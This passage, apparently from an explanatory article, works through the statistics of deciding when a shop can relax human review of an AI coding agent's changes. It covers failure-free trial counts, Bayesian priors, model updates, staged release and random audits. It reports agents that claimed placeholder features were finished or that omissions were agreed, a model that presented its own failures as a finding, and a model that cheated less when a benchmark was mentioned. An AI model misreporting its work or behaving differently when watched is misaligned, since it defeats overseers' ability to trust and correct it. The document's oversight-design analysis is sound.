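| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 days |

Gorman points out that going from 90% to 99% reliability is a tenfold improvement, and says that getting from there to 99.9% is just as hard. Each step also takes ten times as many failure-free trials to demonstrate as the one before.

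The more a bad change could cost, the lower the agent's error rate must be to justify less checking. With the shop's earlier figures, if a bad change costs $5,000, a check stops paying for itself when the error rate falls to about 0.9%. About 330 changes without an error would show that the rate is that low, which would take just over eight days. If a bad change costs $440,000, the break-even rate is about 1 in 10,000, and the trial would take two years.

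Few trials finish without a failure. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3, so a shop that sees one bad change would need a trial of about 530 changes to show a failure rate below 0.9%. The shop should fix the length of the trial in advance, because if it restarts the count after every failure and waits for 300 clean changes in a row, even an agent that gets 1% of changes wrong will pass after about 1,900 changes on average, or seven weeks.

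The formula also covers only detected failures. If the shop's checks catch 80% of bad changes, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 37,500 clean results instead of 30,000.

### How much testing can show

Engineers met this problem with aircraft. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, a test to show that software meets this requirement would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

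Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the average running time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest can go undetected for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the record from before the fix is weaker evidence of how the program will behave afterwards.

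An agent is faster to test than an aircraft, because a team can run hundreds of copies at once and get through 30,000 practice tickets in days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test harness and its standard of right answers are trustworthy. The shop would need 30,000 realistic tickets with correct answers. If the answers overlooked repeat purchases, the agent could make the gift-card mistake hundreds of times and still have a clean record.

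They also reject the idea that testing has a fixed numerical limit. A claim about reliability always comes with a degree of confidence. How much reliability people can claim, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

### Starting from what the shop already knows

The rule of three uses only the trial's results. A Bayesian analysis first uses earlier evidence to assign a probability to each possible error rate, then updates those probabilities as results come in. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgment to remain important here, because much of the uncertainty about software comes from gaps in people's knowledge.

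Suppose the shop is already confident, to a degree θ, that its agent never fails at one narrow kind of task. To be cautious, it assumes that otherwise the error rate is only just above the limit b, where a faulty agent is most likely to get through the trial unnoticed. After n clean trials, its confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a final confidence of 95%, this gives:

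| Confidence before the trial | Clean trials | Time at 40 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 | 736 days |
| 80% | 15,600 | 390 days |
| 90% | 7,500 | 187 days |
| 95% | None | None |

Prior evidence can therefore shorten the trial a lot, but only if it is strong. Starting at 50% saves the shop two weeks, while a shop that starts at 95% has made its decision before the trial begins, and whether that decision is sound depends on whether the 95% was justified.

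A starting confidence of 90% may be reasonable for a small program with a proof. It is harder to defend for an agent that can write two different patches for the same ticket. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects figures on how well good engineering practices work, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, the starting confidence is largely opinion. The Bayesian reply is right in principle, and it is most useful for narrow, repetitive tasks with a long record. For anything broader, people would mostly end up arguing about the starting confidence instead of the length of the trial.

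### When the record stops applying

Model versions rarely last 750 days. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led a test of real office tasks at the research group Epoch AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). By mid-November both had successors. If the shop keeps one version for five months, it collects 6,000 results at 40 a day, and a perfect record shows only that the error rate is below 1 in 2,000. After two months, a perfect record would show only that the rate is below 1 in 800. OpenAI claims that the new Astra improves on its earlier models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The new version may well be better on average, but it could still be worse at the shop's payment code.

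An agent's tasks can change while its model stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. A thousand good spelling corrections are therefore very little evidence that an agent will handle a database migration correctly.

An agent's results are also not always independent. If the agent applies one correction to 200 product pages, the shop has something closer to one trial than 200. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out which doubts about independence should worry an assessor most. Dependence is harmful when it makes a run without failures likely even though the failure rate is above the limit. A month of similar tickets would have this effect.

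An agent's failure rate with ordinary customers doesn't predict how often it will fail under attack, because attackers keep trying until something works. A failure that ordinary customers would trigger once in 10,000 messages can happen every day once an attacker finds it.

An agent may also behave differently in a trial than in ordinary work. In peralice's tentative tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less on one task when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. The shop should therefore base its record on ordinary work and check that work afterwards, where the agent can't see the checking. Otherwise the agent's behaviour could change as soon as the checks stop.

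### How reliable agents are now

An agent can be worth trusting without being nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make many mistakes, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. If the shop's programmers get 2% of spelling corrections wrong, about 150 corrections without an error would suggest that the agent does no worse.

For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities from the manuals alone. The programs ranged from about 400 lines to almost 20,000. The researchers then fuzz tested both the new versions and the latest human-written ones, feeding each program large numbers of random or altered inputs and recording whether it crashed or hung (stopped responding). They traced each failure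 to its cause and counted each cause once per program.

| Failures found | Human-written versions | AI-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

No AI-written program had more failures than its human-written counterpart. The two crashes in the AI versions came from existing libraries that the human versions also used. Hangs made up three of the AI versions' five failures and four of the human versions' 19, so the study's description of AI code as more prone to hangs is true only as a share of failures. One of the hangs came from an inefficient algorithm that needed more than ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

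Fuzz testing doesn't show whether a program gives the right answers, and a program can avoid crashes by doing less. The AI version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, avoided one crash because it silently discards accented letters and other non-English characters typed at its prompt, while the human version accepts them.

The AI programs had also been through far more checking than most software gets. Separate agents audited each one repeatedly, and a person settled ambiguities in the manuals. This checking still missed a lot. The new version of make, a tool that builds other software, passed all the agents' own tests and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. Shafique and colleagues found this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and the repairs took about another week. The text viewer less passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, although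 eleven of its options did nothing. The agents sometimes reported a feature as finished when they had written only a placeholder, or claimed that somebody had agreed to leave it out.

The study is therefore good evidence that agents can produce very reliable programs when their work is heavily checked. It is also evidence against skipping the checks, because a team that trusted the agents and accepted `make` unchecked would have received a program that barely worked.

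Results are poorer on less clearly defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models doing tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for staff, not even the two at the top of its benchmark index. A high place on that index is therefore weak evidence that an agent's work can go unchecked.

In the October test, the two leading models met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a pilot experiment from the test in which GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and anyone who read only the write-up could have believed it.

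Epoch's tasks include research planning and graphic design, but the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. The flat revert rate at the company that doubled its output suggests that lighter checking doesn't cause an immediate collapse in quality. These results support relaxing checks one task at a time, starting with narrow tasks where mistakes are easy to see, rather than trusting an agent in general because it does well on benchmarks.

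### A procedure for relaxing checks

1. Log every outcome by type of task, along with the model version, tools and instructions. Count a change as good only after its faults have had time to appear, which for the gift-card mistake meant the end of the month.
2. Before the trial, use the possible loss to set an acceptable error rate for each type and the number of trials that would show it.
3. When a type of task qualifies, drop the most expensive check first. Keep automatic checks that cost almost nothing.
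4. Release unchecked changes to a small share of users first, with automatic rollback, which restores the previous version when a monitor detects trouble.
5. Audit a random sample of whatever now goes through unchecked.
6. Restore the checks after a serious failure, when the audits pass a limit agreed in advance, or when the model, its tools or its permissions change.

Logging by type matters because a combined record can hide how little the shop knows. Suppose 680 changes have all been good:

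| Type of task | Good changes | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling on help pages | 600 | 0.5% |
| Dependency updates | 60 | 5% |
| Payment code | 20 | 14% |
| All together | 680 | 0.4% |

Where the break-even rate is 0.9%, only the spelling corrections can go unchecked, even though the combined figure seems to justify dropping every check. The payment code could have an error rate of more than one in ten. Meta's RADAR already makes a similar distinction by letting through more changes from bots whose particular task has a good record.

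**Staged release** limits the damage a fault does before people discover it. Suppose the shop takes 5,000 orders a day and a change spoils one order in 500. A full release spoils ten orders a day, while a release to 5% of customers spoils one every two days. The fault also takes longer to detect in the smaller release. The shop needs 1,500 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spoiled order, which takes about seven hours at full release and six days at 5%. The wait is worthwhile if people take a day or more to notice spoiled orders, because a full release would spoil ten a day in the meantime.

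**Automatic rollback** needs a signal that a program can measure, such as the share of payments that fail in ten minutes. The shop should rehearse the rollback, because the old code may not be able to read data that the new code has saved. A fault that produces no signal, such as the lost gift cards that looked like successful payments, won't trigger a rollback.

### How slowly audits reveal a decline

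Random audits can find faults that monitors miss, but they can be slow to reveal that an agent has got worse. Suppose the agent now produces 200 otherwise unchecked outputs a day, people audit 10 of them, and the share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 3%. The auditors will go from finding a bad output about once every ten days to about once every three, and they are still quite likely to go three days without finding any.

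Over 30 days, the shop audits 300 outputs and should find about three bad ones at the old rate and nine at the new one. If it raises an alarm at seven bad outputs, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and an 80% chance of noticing the rise. If it uses only one week of audits and raises an alarm at three, the false alarm rate is the same, but the chance of noticing the rise is only 35%.

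By the end of the month, the agent has produced about 180 bad outputs, and about 171 of them have gone through without an audit. These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad output they see. If they recognise only half, they find about 4.5 a month at the new rate, and an alarm set at five would miss the rise more often than not.

Auditing 40 outputs a day would give the same 300 results in about a week. If that costs too much, the shop can audit a larger share of the types of work where a mistake would be most expensive. It can also record every model update in the log, so that the auditors check most carefully in the weeks when a sudden decline is most likely.

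### After a model update

Aviation rules tie a tool's qualification to one project, but a shop that started over with every new model would never relax any checks. It can reuse some of the old record. For example, it could keep 300 past tickets with known outcomes, run the new version on them in staging, and compare the results with the old ones. If all 300 are good, the new version's error rate on similar tickets is probably below 1%. The shop then restores full checks on live work and removes them again one type of work at a time, starting where a mistake would do the least harm.

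Aleti and colleagues argue that nobody can establish trustworthiness once and for all, and that people can lose trust abruptly after a failure. A written rule for restoring checks helps with both problems by keeping a busy team from ignoring a model update and from bringing back human review for everything after one embarrassing mistake in a help page.

### Losses that rollback cannot undo

Rollback replaces the code, but it doesn't reverse what the code has already done:

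- Leaked data, such as customers' addresses, stays leaked. The shop can replace a leaked password or access token, though not before somebody may have used it.
- Deleted records don't come back with the old code, and a backup lacks anything added since the last copy.
- If a program has written wrong prices for a week, those prices remain in the database among the right ones, and somebody has to work out which are which.
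- Refunds, emails and orders to suppliers have already left the shop.

A good record is rarely long enough to justify dropping the checks on work like this. Suppose a leak would expose 50,000 customers and cost the shop $20 for each, or $1 million in total. With the earlier figures for the check, the break-even error rate is about 1 in 23,000. Showing that the agent's error rate is below that would take about 69,000 changes without an error, or nearly five years at 40 a day. The shop can keep checking such changes, or take away the agent's access to the addresses.
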